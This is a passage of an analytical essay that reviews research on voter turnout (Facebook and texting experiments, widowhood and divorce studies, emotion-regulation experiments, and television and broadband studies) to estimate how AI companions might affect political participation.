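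The effect of encouraging someone to vote doesn't seem to spread far beyond their household. *How voter mobilization from short text messages travels*, a Danish study, cites an American experiment with mailings in which the effect spread between housemates but showed no sign of spreading between households. A postcard showing a voter her own voting record worked better when the people she lived with were regular voters, according to research summarized in *Social networks and voter turnout*.

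Friends who live elsewhere have influence if they are close. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) varied the reminder to vote that Facebook showed its American users on the day of the 2010 congressional election. Some users saw the names and pictures of friends who had already reported voting, and others saw only practical information. Users who saw their friends were 2.08% more likely to say they had voted, but only 0.39% more likely to have voted according to official records. Asking companion users whether they voted may therefore be an unreliable way to study their turnout.

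The reminders directly increased turnout by about 60,000 people and indirectly, through friends, by another 280,000. Nearly all of the indirect effect was between close friends, who probably also met face to face.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election, but separated two parts of the message: a banner at the top of the page, with a button for telling friends "I'm a voter" and a link to the polling place, and a story in the user's feed showing that a friend had voted. Together they raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points among more than 14 million people matched to voting records. Each close friend who got the banner raised a person's turnout by a further 0.10 points. People had about five such friends, so the effect through friends was about twice the direct effect.

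When someone got only the feed stories, there was no measurable effect on their close friends. Jones and colleagues warn that the stories also lacked the button and the link, so their placement may not explain the result. Still, the result fits a pattern in which online messages have an initial effect and people who know each other carry it further.

The contrast between a friend and an organization is much sharper with text messages. *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout* (Schein, Vafa and colleagues) studied Outvote, an app that helped people text their friends before the 2018 midterm elections. Users chose which contacts to text, and the app silently skipped each one with a probability of 5%, which gave the researchers a random comparison group.

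Among people who got a text only because the app hadn't skipped them, the text raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points, though the uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 15.3). Users often stopped before the end of their list and sometimes went back to text a friend the app had skipped, so the random skips determined whether a text was sent for only about one person in six. Schein and colleagues had to narrow the sample to get a usable estimate. Estimates for the same app in the 2020 presidential election were weaker.

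About 98% of the texts used the app's standard wording or nearly so, such as a reminder of the date and where to find a polling place. Northeastern Global News (2026) reports that similar texts from organizations to strangers in the same election raised turnout by 0.25 points. The two groups of recipients differed, and people chose which friends to text, so the ratio between 8.3 and 0.25 means little. Still, even the bottom of the friends' interval is almost five times the strangers' effect. Since the wording was nearly the same, the sender is the obvious explanation for the difference.

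### When a husband or wife is gone

Most of these experiments gave people extra encouragement to vote, whereas an AI companion would reduce the encouragement they already get. Some of the best evidence on losing company comes from people whose husband or wife has died.

In *Widowhood Effects in Voter Participation*, Hobbs, Christakis and Fowler linked nearly six million California voter records to the federal register of deaths. Voter files don't record marriages, so they counted two voters as a couple if they shared an address and a surname and were within 15 years of each other in age. This gave them about 60,000 people whose partner died in the months before or after one of three statewide elections in 2009 and 2010. They compared these people with others whose partner was alive, matched on age, sex, party, the couple's age gap and voting in four earlier elections.

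Turnout was already 2 or 3 points lower among people whose partner would die a year or more after the election, perhaps because many of them were caring for someone ill. It was 22 points lower among those whose partner died around election day. Turnout recovered for about three months after the death, then settled at 9.1 points below that of the comparison group, 83% of whom voted. So about one in nine people who would otherwise have voted had stopped, and Hobbs and colleagues found little further recovery over the year and a half they could observe.

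Grief must explain much of the initial plunge. It explains the lasting drop less well, partly because the size of that drop depended on how often the dead partner used to vote:

- 14.5 points if the partner had voted more often than the survivor
- 9.1 points if they had the same record
- 5.2 points if the partner had voted less often

Grief probably doesn't explain the gap, since people presumably don't grieve less for a spouse who skipped primaries. Poor health is a more plausible explanation, because the less regular voter in a couple may also be the frailer one. But if health were the cause, the gap should have been smaller among younger people, who are rarely disabled, and it was about the same at every age.

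About half of the widowed people who lived with another registered voter, usually a grown child or another relative, returned to their old voting habits within a year and a half, compared with 20% to 30% of those living alone. This evidence is weaker because nobody assigned the living arrangements at random, and relatives who take in a widowed parent may be supportive in other ways. Taken together, the results are good evidence that much of the lasting drop in voting comes from losing the person who got you to the polls and having nobody to take over.

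Hobbs and colleagues say they don't know why individual widows and widowers stop voting. The late spouse might have nagged them to vote, driven them to the polls, filled in a postal ballot at the same table or made voting an outing. Turnout fell by 5.2 points even among people who had been the keener voter in the couple. This suggests that company helps even people who weren't relying on their spouse to persuade them, though some of the drop may still be due to grief.

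Divorce removes a partner without a death. Swedish registers show how it affected turnout among about 370,000 couples across three general elections between 1994 and 2018. Compared with three years before the divorce, turnout in the year it happened was about 7.5 percentage points lower among women and slightly over 8 points lower among men. Seven years after the divorce, turnout was still about 3 points lower among women and 5.5 points lower among men. Lower income, moving house and having fewer children at home accounted for only about a quarter of the initial drop.

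As in California, turnout fell more for the partner who had relied on the other. When Swedish marriages ended, the drop was larger for people who had voted less before they married, and these were more often the husbands. Getting married had raised turnout for both partners, by 1 to 1.5 points more for men. The same pattern in two countries, after two very different kinds of loss, is hard to explain by grief or the quirks of Californian elections.

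Reminders and social pressure tend to have less effect in big elections, as the experiments with letters, flyers and friends' texts all suggest. The effect of losing a partner weakens less. Hobbs and colleagues found a drop in turnout of about 10 points in both a primary and a general election, although they had no presidential election to study, and the Swedish drop occurred in national elections where nearly 90% of people vote. One more campaign message makes little difference when a dozen others are arriving, but a partner may provide something that campaigns don't replace.

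### From a spouse to a companion

The widowhood figure is a poor estimate of the effect of AI companions, because a companion seldom replaces a spouse. A widow loses the person she ate with, talked to about the news and perhaps went to vote with. The evidence suggests that fairly heavy users of companions lose about 15 minutes of human contact a day on a high estimate, and possibly none.

DellaVigna and colleagues' model allows a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose that a woman spends two hours a day with other people and that an AI companion replaces 15 minutes of this, or an eighth. If the five people who would have asked whether she voted are spread evenly over that time, she loses an eighth of the questions. Together, the five questions raise her chance of voting by 2 percentage points, so the loss lowers it by a quarter of a point. This small effect applies only to someone who uses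 a companion heavily.

The questions are unlikely to be spread that evenly, because some people always ask and others never do. Company on the way to the polls comes from even fewer people. Hobbs and colleagues point out that it would be unusual to invite a friend along to vote unless you were both very political. Most people who go to the polls with somebody go with a person they live with, and having an AI companion doesn't change who they live with. A husband will still know whether his wife voted, however long she spends talking to an AI.

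This suggests that AI companions affect voting least among people in shared households and more among those who live alone and depend on friends. For someone who lives alone, five or so close friends like those in the Facebook experiments may be the only people who notice whether she votes. If she sees one of them much less, she could lose more than an eighth of her reasons to vote.

Some of the lost contact would not have encouraged her to vote. If her friends never vote, they are unlikely to think less of her for staying at home, and s_V − s_N may be close to zero in their company. She might even feel more pressure to vote if she saw less of them. A model that assumes every lost hour of contact would have encouraged her to vote will overestimate the effect.

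A companion could also reduce turnout without displacing anyone, by making it easier not to look for new company after a loss. In the California data, after a year and a half, turnout was about 6 points below the expected level among people living with another registered voter and about 10 points below among people living alone. Suppose a widower who would have joined a weekly lunch club talks to a companion instead. Researchers would find no fall in his time with others, because he hasn't lost any existing contact, but his turnout may not recover. This could plausibly reduce his turnout by at most the 4-point gap between the two groups, since a weekly lunch involves less contact than living with a daughter, and part of the gap probably reflects differences between people who live with relatives and people who don't.

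Companions keeping people from making new friends seems a more realistic danger than companions breaking up existing friendships. People often turn to companions when they need new friends, and old friends already have some hold on a person, which makes them harder to replace than friends she hasn't made yet. The effect would also be slow and hard to notice, because everyone involved could honestly say that the companion had helped.

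An AI companion can't do several of the things that the person it replaces did to help the user vote. It has no vote, so it can't set an example or suggest going together. It won't be in the queue to notice if the user doesn't come. It can give directions, but if the user needs a lift, someone with a car still has to offer one.

### Being alone and feeling lonely

Much of the public worry about companions concerns loneliness. We would expect lonely people to vote less even if loneliness had no effect on them, because ill health, poverty, moving house and divorce all tend to make people lonely and can also keep them from voting. Disability alone may lower turnout by as much as 20 percentage points, according to research that Hobbs and colleagues cite.

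The widowhood and divorce studies deal with this problem better than most surveys could. The California study matches people on past voting, which removes many lasting differences between them, and the Swedish study compares the same couples before and after they separate. In Sweden, a drop in turnout of about 6 points remained after accounting for income, moves and children at home. Together, these studies are good evidence that losing a partner lowers turnout.

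But voter files and population registers show who lived with whom, not how anyone felt. People can be lonely in a busy house or content living alone. In California, the presence of another registered voter in the household predicted recovery.

The effect of AI companions on turnout depends largely on whether lonely people stay home because of the feeling itself or because they have nobody to ask them to vote, remind them and come along. If the feeling keeps them home, relieving it should raise turnout. If they need somebody to prompt and accompany them, relieving their loneliness won't raise turnout, and it may remove the discomfort that would have led them to seek company. The evidence on spouses favours the second explanation. Turnout after a partner's death differs by the dead partner's voting record, which is hard to explain through loneliness unless people miss regular voters more.

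This also means that trials that measure only loneliness can't settle whether companions make users less likely to vote. A trial could find that users feel no lonelier, or even feel better, while the number of people likely to ask them about the election has fallen from five to three.

### If the companion asks

A company could try to make up for the lost contact with other people by having its companion ask every user whether she has voted. (Reminding only some users is a way to influence an election result, and belongs with deliberate attempts to keep people from voting.) In the model of voting to tell others, the question would motivate her to vote only if she prefers that the companion see her as a voter and would mind lying to it.

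Attachment gives some reason to expect both. People in the month-long British trial of companions grew sadder about their conversations ending, and somebody who minds saying goodbye to an AI may also mind disappointing it. People also respond to even limited scrutiny. The Hawthorne letter in Michigan told recipients only that researchers would check the voting records, and promised not to contact them or tell anyone. It still raised turnout by 0.7 percentage points more than the letter that appealed to duty.

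Those researchers, however, were human and were going to look at the records, whereas a companion usually has only the user's word. DellaVigna and colleagues found that the pressure comes mainly from the unpleasantness of admitting that you didn't vote, and a companion built for warmth tends to make admissions pleasant. If a user says she didn't vote because she was tired and it was raining, it will probably sympathize. She then no longer minds looking like a non-voter, the gap between s_V and s_N closes, and expecting the companion to ask whether she voted stops being a reason to vote, even if she is fond of it.

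A company could build a companion that showed disappointment, but users might not put up with it. Many people who got the Neighbors letter in Michigan called the number on it and demanded to be taken off the mailing list. People tolerate this sort of pressure from friends because they would lose a lot by ending the friendship. A company that charges a subscription knows that users can easily drop an app.

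The companion could give her a real audience by telling her friends whether she had voted, which would raise π in the same way the Michigan letters did. But this would betray her confidence, and few people would keep confiding in a companion that did it.

A reminder can work without shaming anyone, because people forget to vote. Impersonal texts give an idea of how large this effect is. In a large 2018 programme of texts to strangers, described by VoteAmerica, messages to people who had requested a postal ballot raised turnout by about 0.21 percentage points. The most effective message thanked recipients for being registered and mentioned that voting records are public, so a little social pressure helped even in texts from strangers.

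Following up also seems to help. *When does increasing mobilization effort increase turnout?* (2016) reports an experiment in which a reminder call raised turnout by 1.2 percentage points among people the campaign had already contacted. A companion is well placed to follow up, since it talks to its user every day and could know that she means to vote after work and tends to forget things when she is busy.

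A companion's reminder to vote probably has an effect somewhere between that of a mass text and that of a text from a friend, which is a very wide range. The effect depends on whether the user takes the reminder as coming from somebody who knows her or as one more notification. Even an effect at the low end, about a quarter of a percentage point, would cancel the loss calculated above for a heavy user who sees her friends for 15 minutes less a day. It would not come close to cancelling the loss for somebody who has stopped seeing the only person who used to take her to vote.

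A fairly simple trial could separate the effect of social pressure from that of a reminder. Some users' companions would remind them to vote. Others would give the same reminder and add that they will ask afterwards whether the user voted, much as the flyers in Chicago did. If public records show the same turnout in both groups, companions can remind people to vote, but people don't care enough about a companion's opinion to vote because of it.

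## How soothing political distress affects political action

An AI companion could also reduce participation by changing how its user feels about politics, even if it doesn't change whom she sees. The argument is that a political event upsets her, which makes her want to do something about it, and that talking to the companion makes her less upset, so she wants to do less. The last step is the weakest, because people also act out of duty, out of habit or because they think they can win, and these motives may remain when the anger fades.

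Psychologists have studied several ways people manage their feelings. Reappraisal means changing how one thinks about an upsetting event to feel less upset, for instance by deciding that it is less serious than it first seemed. Distraction means focusing on something else.

An ordinary supportive reply often combines reappraisal and distraction. Suppose the woman whose library is closing tells her companion that she is furious with the council. It replies that of course she is angry, since she has taken her children to the library every Saturday for years. It adds that the council can still change its mind and that the next branch is only ten minutes away by bus, then asks how her sister's visit went. The remarks about the council and the bus are reappraisal, and the question about her sister is distraction. The opening remark lets her anger stand, which psychologists call acceptance. Acceptance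 may matter a good deal for whether comfort demobilizes people.

### Clinton voters after the 2016 election

Ford, Feinberg and colleagues (2018) conducted the main test of this argument in *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*. They studied 1,552 Hillary Clinton voters, in six separate samples, because Donald Trump's victory had given these voters good reason to be upset.

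In the weeks after the 2016 election, researchers asked 140 Berkeley students how much they had tried to see the result in a less negative light, which psychologists call reappraisal, and whether they had protested, donated money or volunteered since. Students who were one standard deviation (SD) above average in reappraisal were about 0.27 SD below average in political action. Among 222 online workers, those one SD above average in reappraisal were 0.15 SD below average in the action they planned to take between then and the day after Trump's inauguration, a period that included the protests planned for that weekend.

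Ford and colleagues contacted 145 of the online workers again in January and asked what political action they had taken. The difference was now 0.09 SD, which was not statistically significant on the standard test but was on a test better suited to data in which many people do nothing. People who had planned to do more generally reported doing more (a correlation of 0.64), so intentions are a reasonable stand-in for activism if people report their activism honestly.

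In March 2017, 590 people across two more samples watched three minutes of news footage about Trump. Those who managed to see the footage in a less negative light were less upset afterwards and planned less political action for the rest of the year.

These results are all correlations, and they may arise because people who found it easy to take a calm view of Trump objected to him less. One of the thoughts that Ford and colleagues later suggested to participants was "It's not all bad—he is trying to protect the country." Someone who sincerely believes that has less reason to protest, whatever their mood. Adjusting for how liberal or conservative people were shrank the average association across the six samples from −0.21 to −0.16, and adjusting for how strongly they opposed Trump might have shrunk it further.

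### People felt better and planned just as much

The last two samples were experiments, which avoid this problem. In June 2017, Ford and colleagues showed participants two minutes of footage from Trump's first 100 days. They told a random half to reappraise what they saw, for example by thinking that it would look like a blip in 20 years, and told the others to let themselves feel whatever came up. Afterwards, everyone rated their emotions from 1 to 7 and said how much political action they planned to take by the end of the year.

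| Average score | Told to reappraise | Told to react naturally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative emotion, first experiment (305 people) | 3.71 | 4.22 |
| Negative emotion, second experiment (295 people) | 3.93 | 4.43 |
| Planned action, first experiment | 16.54 | 14.94 |
| Planned action, second experiment | 16.93 | 16.55 |

Reappraisal reduced negative emotion by about 0.3 SD in both experiments but didn't reduce planned action. People who reappraised planned slightly more action, by 0.12 and 0.03 SD, but differences that small could easily be due to chance.

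Ford and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reappraisal can hinder political action, because they found an indirect effect through emotion. In the first experiment, reappraisal reduced negative emotion by 0.30 SD, and people who were one SD less upset planned 0.28 SD less action. Multiplying the two gives a reduction in planned action of about 0.08 SD, close to the 0.09 they report. In the second experiment, the reduction is 0.06 SD.

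Even if this indirect effect is real, it is small. A loss of 0.09 SD is a little over one point in six months, on a scale where one protest or a donation of up to $20 counts as one point.

The effect of distress on political plans may also not be real. The researchers randomly assigned people to reappraise, but they didn't randomly assign how upset people were within each group. People who care a lot about politics tend to get more upset by it and also plan to do more, so distress and plans to act would be correlated even if calming someone down had no effect on her plans.

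Ford and colleagues checked whether the total effect vanished because people had ignored the instructions, but they mostly hadn't. The researchers favor the explanation that feeling calmer weakened the motive to act, while being told to calm down made some people want to assert their independence or prove that they were good citizens. This is plausible, but they didn't measure this resistance to being told what to do, which is called reactance. Another possible explanation is that feeling a little calmer about one video doesn't change anyone's plans for the next six months.

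If reactance (resistance to being told what to do) hid a real drop in participants' willingness to act, the experiments understate how much companions could reduce political action. A companion seldom tells anyone to reappraise. It offers a calmer view during a conversation, often to someone who came looking for one and so has little reason to resist. But if calming people doesn't change their political plans, this gentler approach wouldn't reduce political action either.

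The experiments don't establish whether reappraisal increases or reduces planned political action. Combining them gives a best estimate of about 0.08 SD more planned action after reappraisal, with a 95% range from roughly 0.09 SD less to 0.24 SD more. That range barely includes a loss the size of the indirect effect and excludes much larger losses.

The content of the reappraisal may also matter. In the first experiment, some of the suggested thoughts, such as that the experience was a wake-up call, were close to a call to action. Ford and colleagues removed these from the second experiment, and the small difference in favour of reappraisal nearly disappeared. The change could be due to chance, but it makes sense that a hopeful thought like "we can do better next time" would comfort people without discouraging them from acting.

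There is better evidence that calming people changes what they do right afterward. Ford and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people received take-it-or-leave-it offers to divide something. Those told to reappraise accepted more unfair offers than others did, presumably because they were less outraged. People respond to an unfair offer in a moment, while their anger is fresh. Deciding whether to go to a library meeting that starts in an hour is more like this than deciding whether to vote in an election next spring.

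### What people wrote down each evening

Ford, Feinberg and others later studied daily life in *The Political is Personal* (2023), this time including Republicans and independents. They asked 198 Americans to keep a diary for two weeks in the winter of 2017–18, and another 811 to keep one for three weeks in November 2019, during the impeachment inquiry into Trump. Each evening, people named a political event they had been thinking about and rated how it made them feel, how well they had managed those feelings, how they were doing in general and how motivated they were to take political action.

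The diaries let the researchers compare each person with herself on other days, so lasting differences between people, such as how much they dislike Trump, don't affect the comparison. People felt worse but were more motivated on days when politics upset them more than usual. On days when they were better at reappraising or distracting themselves, they felt better but were less motivated.

These changes were small. In the first diary study, motivation averaged 2.4 on a seven-point scale. It was 0.07 points lower for each extra point of success at reappraisal and 0.10 points lower for each extra point of success at distraction. In the larger second study, the corresponding drops were 0.02 and 0.03. Someone three points less upset than usual, which is a big change on a seven-point scale, would be about 0.3 points less motivated based on the first study and 0.15 points less motivated based on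 the second.

Even these numbers may be too high. A politician's silly remark is easier to put out of mind than a government shutdown, and it also gives people less reason to protest. The diaries would therefore show less motivation to act on calmer days even if managing one's feelings had no effect on motivation.

Distraction seems to matter at least as much as reappraisal. When the researchers analysed the strategies together in the second study, people were still clearly less motivated on days when they successfully distracted themselves, while the result for reappraisal was borderline. A companion can distract someone from politics with any absorbing conversation about something else, even if it has no skill at reframing politics.

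In one of two later experiments, 922 people watched either political television or something neutral. The political material made people angrier, sadder and more worried, and the more upset they were, the more they wanted to act. It included clips from *Tucker Carlson Tonight* and *The Rachel Maddow Show*, according to the University of Toronto's *Researchers find a daily dose of politics leads to stress*.

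In the other experiment, 1,277 people watched political clips after being told to reappraise, distract themselves, accept their feelings or respond naturally. Reappraisal and distraction reduced every negative emotion the researchers measured. People who were less upset had higher well-being and less motivation to act, so the researchers again found that these strategies indirectly reduced motivation by reducing negative emotion. The finding has the same weakness as in 2018. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not how upset people were, so something else may explain why calmer people were less motivated.

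In *Political Is Personal*, Bao, Duker and Ashokkumar (2026) surveyed 1,188 people in five waves during the 2024 US election. They also found that people who were better at managing their emotions felt better and intended to take less political action. The link between calm and inaction is therefore not limited to Clinton voters or the 2016 election, though the evidence is still correlational and concerns intended rather than actual political action.

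Companions could demobilize one political side more than the other if comfort affected that side more. In the first diary study, distraction was followed by a clear drop in motivation among liberals (0.12 points for each point of success) but not among conservatives (0.03). However, this was one of dozens of comparisons, and there was no such difference between Democrats and Republicans, so it is a weak basis for predicting that companions would favour either side.

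### Anger, fear and sadness

Comfort might affect action differently depending on which feeling it relieves. Political scientists have often focused on anger. Valentino, Brader and colleagues found in 2011 that anger increased Americans' political participation more than anxiety or enthusiasm did. The usual explanation is that angry people blame someone for the problem and feel able to do something about it, whereas anxiety makes people cautious.

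The diaries show a much smaller difference between emotions. In the first study, each extra point of anger on a given day came with 0.09 points more motivation, compared with 0.06 for fear, sadness, disgust and moral outrage, and the margins of error overlap. The 2018 studies also found about the same results for anger as for a mixture of shame, disgust, regret, sadness and worry.

Ford and colleagues suggest that what an emotion is about matters more than which emotion it is. Someone afraid of what will happen to her if she protests may stay at home, while someone afraid of what the government will do next may protest. If they are right, a companion can't avoid demobilizing people just by leaving their anger alone and soothing their fears, because fear about a political event can also be a reason to act on it.

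The effect also depends on what replaces the bad feeling. A companion that turns anger into contentment removes a motive for political action, but one that turns it into hope may supply another. Researchers have linked hope to collective action. In the University of Toronto's *Too upset to stay engaged?*, Ford recommends cultivating hope as a way to stay engaged without being miserable. None of these studies randomly assigned people to feel hopeful, so the idea that hope leads to action is promising but not established.

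Some people also take political action because it makes them feel better. For them, talking to a companion can serve the same purpose as going to a meeting. If the woman would have gone to the meeting to cope with her distress about the library closure, forty minutes of sympathy from her companion may leave her with no need to go. Ford and colleagues raise a version of this possibility, in which people who succeed in calming themselves never try action, but they didn't test it.

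### From activism to voting

The 2018 studies measured many kinds of political action, but voting wasn't one of them. The longest list covered:

- looking for political news
- posting on social media
- talking about politics with people who agree
- talking about it with people who don't
- donating
- volunteering
- contacting representatives
- protesting

The researchers also chose only people who had just voted, so their results can't show what would make a voter stay at home.

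Soothing political distress probably affects voting less than protest. Voting takes less time than most protests and happens on a fixed date. Many people also vote out of duty or habit, so a regular voter can become much less angry and still vote.

Soothing someone's political distress should be less likely to keep her from voting than from protesting, because the effect would have to last until election day. A calming conversation in March might lead her to skip a protest that evening, but by November there will have been many more events to upset her. The companion would have to keep calming her until then, and the improvement in mood from a warm companion shrinks within weeks.

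Activism and voting can move in opposite directions. Research by the political scientist Christopher Ojeda, described in PsyPost's *Personal crises reduce voter turnout but can spur other political action*, found that personal crises made people less likely to vote but could lead them to take part in politics in other ways. So even convincing evidence that comfort reduces protest would not show that it reduces turnout.

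### When relief could raise turnout

Ojeda argues that turnout is lower because people coping with job loss, medical bills or rising housing costs are overwhelmed rather than indifferent. A companion could help them by listening or by finding the right form to fill in. Such comfort would raise turnout if it left them with enough energy to vote.

Depression is the clearest case. In earlier research, Ojeda found lower turnout among depressed Americans, and he and Claudia Landwehr found in a comparison across countries that people with more symptoms of depression took part in politics less. Depression drains energy and makes effort seem pointless, so in the calculus of voting it raises C, the effort of going to vote, and probably lowers D, the benefit of having voted.

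Distress about politics seems to encourage participation, while depression discourages it. A companion may relieve both in the same conversation, so its overall effect depends on how many users have each and how much relief changes their turnout. Suppose 1,000 people use a companion. It eases political anger in 900 of them and lowers their turnout by 0.1 percentage points, a loss of about one vote. The other 100 are depressed, and relief raises their turnout by 3 points, a gain of three votes. Total turnout rises by about two votes, even though most users became slightly less likely to vote.

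The evidence on companions gives little reason to count on those three votes. In the British trial, a warmer AI made no difference to people's emotional health after a month. In the French trial, people who had a personal conversation with an AI every day became more depressed than those who carried on as usual. If that result holds up, companions could lower turnout by making people feel worse rather than by soothing them. This harm would be easy to miss because people enjoy the conversations.

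Poor health or poverty may cause both depression and low turnout, as they may with loneliness. Relieving the depression would leave those causes in place, so the link between depression and turnout doesn't prove that treating depression gets people to vote. A companion might raise turnout more by helping someone apply for a postal ballot than by cheering them up.

Political distress can also become too much to bear. Ford told the University of Toronto that staying mad for a long time is "a heavy burden", and that people who look apathetic may be protecting themselves. Someone who finds the news unbearable may stop following it. If an AI companion makes the news bearable, that person may do a little less politically this week but still be taking part a year from now. The diaries lasted three weeks at most, which is too short to show whether this happens.

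### Comfort that leaves the anger alone

Acceptance is a way to support people without trying to change what they feel. In the second diary study, people who were better at accepting their emotions about politics had slightly higher well-being, but they were no less upset and no less motivated to act. This is what one would expect if being upset is what motivates people.

But the benefit was small. People who were generally one point better at acceptance scored 0.12 points higher on well-being, while on days when people were one point more accepting than usual, their well-being was only 0.01 points higher. In the experiment with 1,277 people, acceptance reduced most negative emotions, though not worry, and indirectly lowered motivation slightly. So acceptance may not entirely avoid the trade-off, but it seems to reduce motivation less than reappraisal or distraction does.

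A sentence or two can determine whether a companion supports a user's anger or starts to talk them out of it. If a woman is angry about a library closure, a companion can tell her that her anger makes sense and ask what the library has meant to her, which supports her without making the closure seem less important. If it immediately tells her about the bus to the next branch, it has started to talk her out of being angry. She may prefer the second reply, and on most subjects it may be the better one, since few people want a companion that refuses to help them put something like a bad day at work in perspective.

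### Chatbots and political anger

Recent experiments suggest that chatbots can change political feelings. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that contact with an AI reduced hostility between supporters of opposing parties. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Americans briefly discussed an issue of their choice with chatbots that posed as supporters of either party and agreed or disagreed with them. Chatbots that defied expectations, such as a supposed supporter of the opposing party who agreed with the participant, reduced polarization.

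Most people would welcome both results, but hostility toward the other party can motivate people to vote, and someone who comes to think better of her opponents may care less about beating them. These chatbots had a specific purpose and talked about politics, whereas users mostly mention politics to an AI companion in passing and want comfort more than a debate. No published experiment appears to have tested whether comfort from a chatbot changes people's later political behavior.

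A companion that instead prods people to act may make them angry with it. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) compared styles of chatbot feedback. People reacted to blunt feedback with more anger and found it less persuasive if the subject affected society at large. A woman who is angry with the council may turn that anger on a companion that tells her to stop complaining and go to the meeting. Mentioning that the meeting starts at half past seven is less likely to annoy her, and it leaves the decision to her while she is still angry enough to go.

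## How entertainment and screen time compete with politics

An AI companion could keep the woman away from the library meeting by taking up her time. If she spends her evenings talking to it about a novel she is writing, she may never read that the council plans to close the library, and so never get angry about it. This could happen even if the companion doesn't calm her or take the place of a friend.

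A person who follows less news and hears less local talk knows less about who is standing and what they would do. In the calculus of voting, this raises C, because she has more to find out before she can vote. It probably also lowers D, because voting feels less worthwhile to someone who doesn't know the candidates. She may also miss the registration deadline and be unable to vote even if she wants to.

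But the effect depends on what the companion displaces. A user will learn less about politics if she spends an hour with it instead of the local paper, but probably not if it replaces an hour of video games. Radio and television may have affected turnout in opposite directions for this reason. David Strömberg found that radio raised turnout in American elections for governor in the 1930s. Gentzkow's *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006) found that television lowered turnout, and suggests that radio displaced less newspaper reading because people can read while they listen. Radio also carried more political content than television.

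### Television reaches America

Some American cities got television more than ten years before others, partly by accident. The Second World War stopped the building of stations, and from 1948 to 1952 the regulator froze new licences while it dealt with interference between broadcasts. These differences in timing let Gentzkow check whether turnout fell when television arrived.

Television tended to reach the largest and richest cities first, so a fall in turnout there might have had other causes. But signals travelled about 100 miles and also reached farming counties near cities. Newton County in Indiana, with 27 people per square mile, was in Chicago's television market. When Gentzkow compared only similar counties, such as those in the least densely populated third, turnout still fell after television arrived.

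Each year of television lowered midterm turnout among eligible voters by about 0.2 percentage points, or 2 points after ten years. In presidential elections the drop was 0.07 points a year, too small to distinguish from zero. Gentzkow's preferred estimate is that television had cut midterm turnout outside the South by 5.6 points by 1970, about half of the decline since the 1950s. Other versions of the calculation give 4.1 or 9.5 points, and he advises a great deal of caution about the totals.

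A 1952 national survey suggests how television competed with politics. People in counties with television were about 28 percentage points less likely to have followed the campaign on the radio and 11 points less likely to have read about it in a newspaper. Many followed it on television instead, but the networks' evening news lasted only 15 minutes, which left little time for individual House of Representatives races. Before the election, intending voters in television counties were 25 points less likely to be able to name the House candidate they planned to vote for. Only 26% of intending voters in the whole sample could.

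Turnout therefore fell most in the kind of election people had stopped hearing about. This is good evidence that television lowered turnout by drawing attention away from political news, though the survey was taken at only one point in time and Gentzkow doesn't claim to have settled the mechanism. Television also kept people at home in the evening, so some of the drop may have come from people spending less time together rather than getting less news.

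He also tested whether television did more harm where a station's area covers many House districts, since the station can give each race less time. Midterm turnout did fall more in those areas. If a lack of information was the reason, people there should also have been worse at naming their candidates, but they were not measurably worse.

Gentzkow also describes a 1992 newspaper strike in Pittsburgh, which isolates the effect of losing news from television's other effects. For eight months, residents had television but no local paper. They knew less about their House candidates than similar people in a nearby county did, but just as much about the presidential race.

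### Entertainment without news in Italy

If entertainment lowers turnout by taking up attention, a channel that shows little else should have a clear effect. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2018) studied such a case in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*. In the early 1980s, Silvio Berlusconi's network, Mediaset, filled 90% of its airtime with light entertainment and films, and aired no newscasts until 1991. In 1985 only about half of Italians could get a good signal, partly because mountains blocked it. Durante and colleagues compared nearby towns whose signals differed because of the terrain.

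In all six national elections from 1994 to 2013, turnout was slightly higher in towns where the signal had been stronger, by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of signal strength. Most of these differences could easily be due to chance, but the margins of error rule out a fall of more than about 0.4 points.

This result weakens the simplest version of the attention argument, but the Italian case differs from the American one in several ways. Italians already had state television, so Mediaset may have displaced other programmes more than it displaced newspapers. Turnout was above 80% in all but the last of these elections, so few people were undecided about whether to vote. Almost every town could watch Mediaset by 1990, and the towns that received it early had it for an average of only three years longer than the others.

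Durante and colleagues found that among people who were under ten in 1985, each standard deviation increase in signal strength was associated with being about 15 points less likely as adults to say they were interested in politics, and about 10 points less likely to belong to an association such as a union or a party. People who were older in 1985 showed no such effect.

An effect on one generation could easily escape notice in a town's total turnout. If people who had watched Mediaset as small children made up a tenth of voters and their turnout fell by 3 points, total turnout would fall by only 0.3 points, about the smallest drop the study could detect. The drop would also take a decade or more to appear, because the children would first have to reach voting age. AI companions are most popular with young people, so any effect they have on turnout could be delayed in the same way.

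Early access to Mediaset also raised the vote share of Berlusconi's party by almost a percentage point in 1994, when he first ran for office. Older viewers probably shifted towards him because they stayed with the network when it introduced newscasts that favoured him. Those who had watched as children seem to have done so because they were less politically engaged and did worse on reading and arithmetic tests, and his party appealed to such voters. Entertainment can therefore help one side without keeping the other side's voters at home.

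### Broadband in three countries

Fast internet access also spread unevenly, often because of how engineers had laid out the telephone network decades earlier. In Germany, homes too far from a telephone exchange could not get broadband over their copper lines. In *E-lections* (2014), Oliver Falck, Robert Gold and Stephan Heblich used this limit to study how broadband affected voting. They found that broadband lowered turnout slightly and did not systematically help any party.

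Alessandro Gavazza, Mattia Nardotto and Tommaso Valletti found in *Internet and Politics* (2019) that turnout in British local elections fell as internet access spread. They attribute the fall, which was largest among younger and less educated people, to the internet displacing newspapers and radio, which carried more news.

In *Politics 2.0* (2018), Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante and Francesco Sobbrio report that broadband substantially lowered turnout in Italian parliamentary elections up to 2008. Over the same years, it raised turnout in referendums and helped local protest groups organize online. After those groups formed a new party, the Five Star Movement, the fall in parliamentary turnout essentially reversed.

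All three teams found that broadband lowered turnout at first, but their findings differ on where and for how long. In Germany, the effect differed between national and local elections, which Falck and colleagues link to broadband displacing national newspapers but not local ones. In Britain, turnout fell in local elections. Both results may be due to what people stopped reading.

The Italian recovery is only limited evidence that companion users would recover in the same way. Broadband drew people away from the news, but it also connected them with others who were fed up with the same politicians. Conversations with a companion are private, so users with the same complaint about the council would not find each other through it.

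### People who can avoid politics

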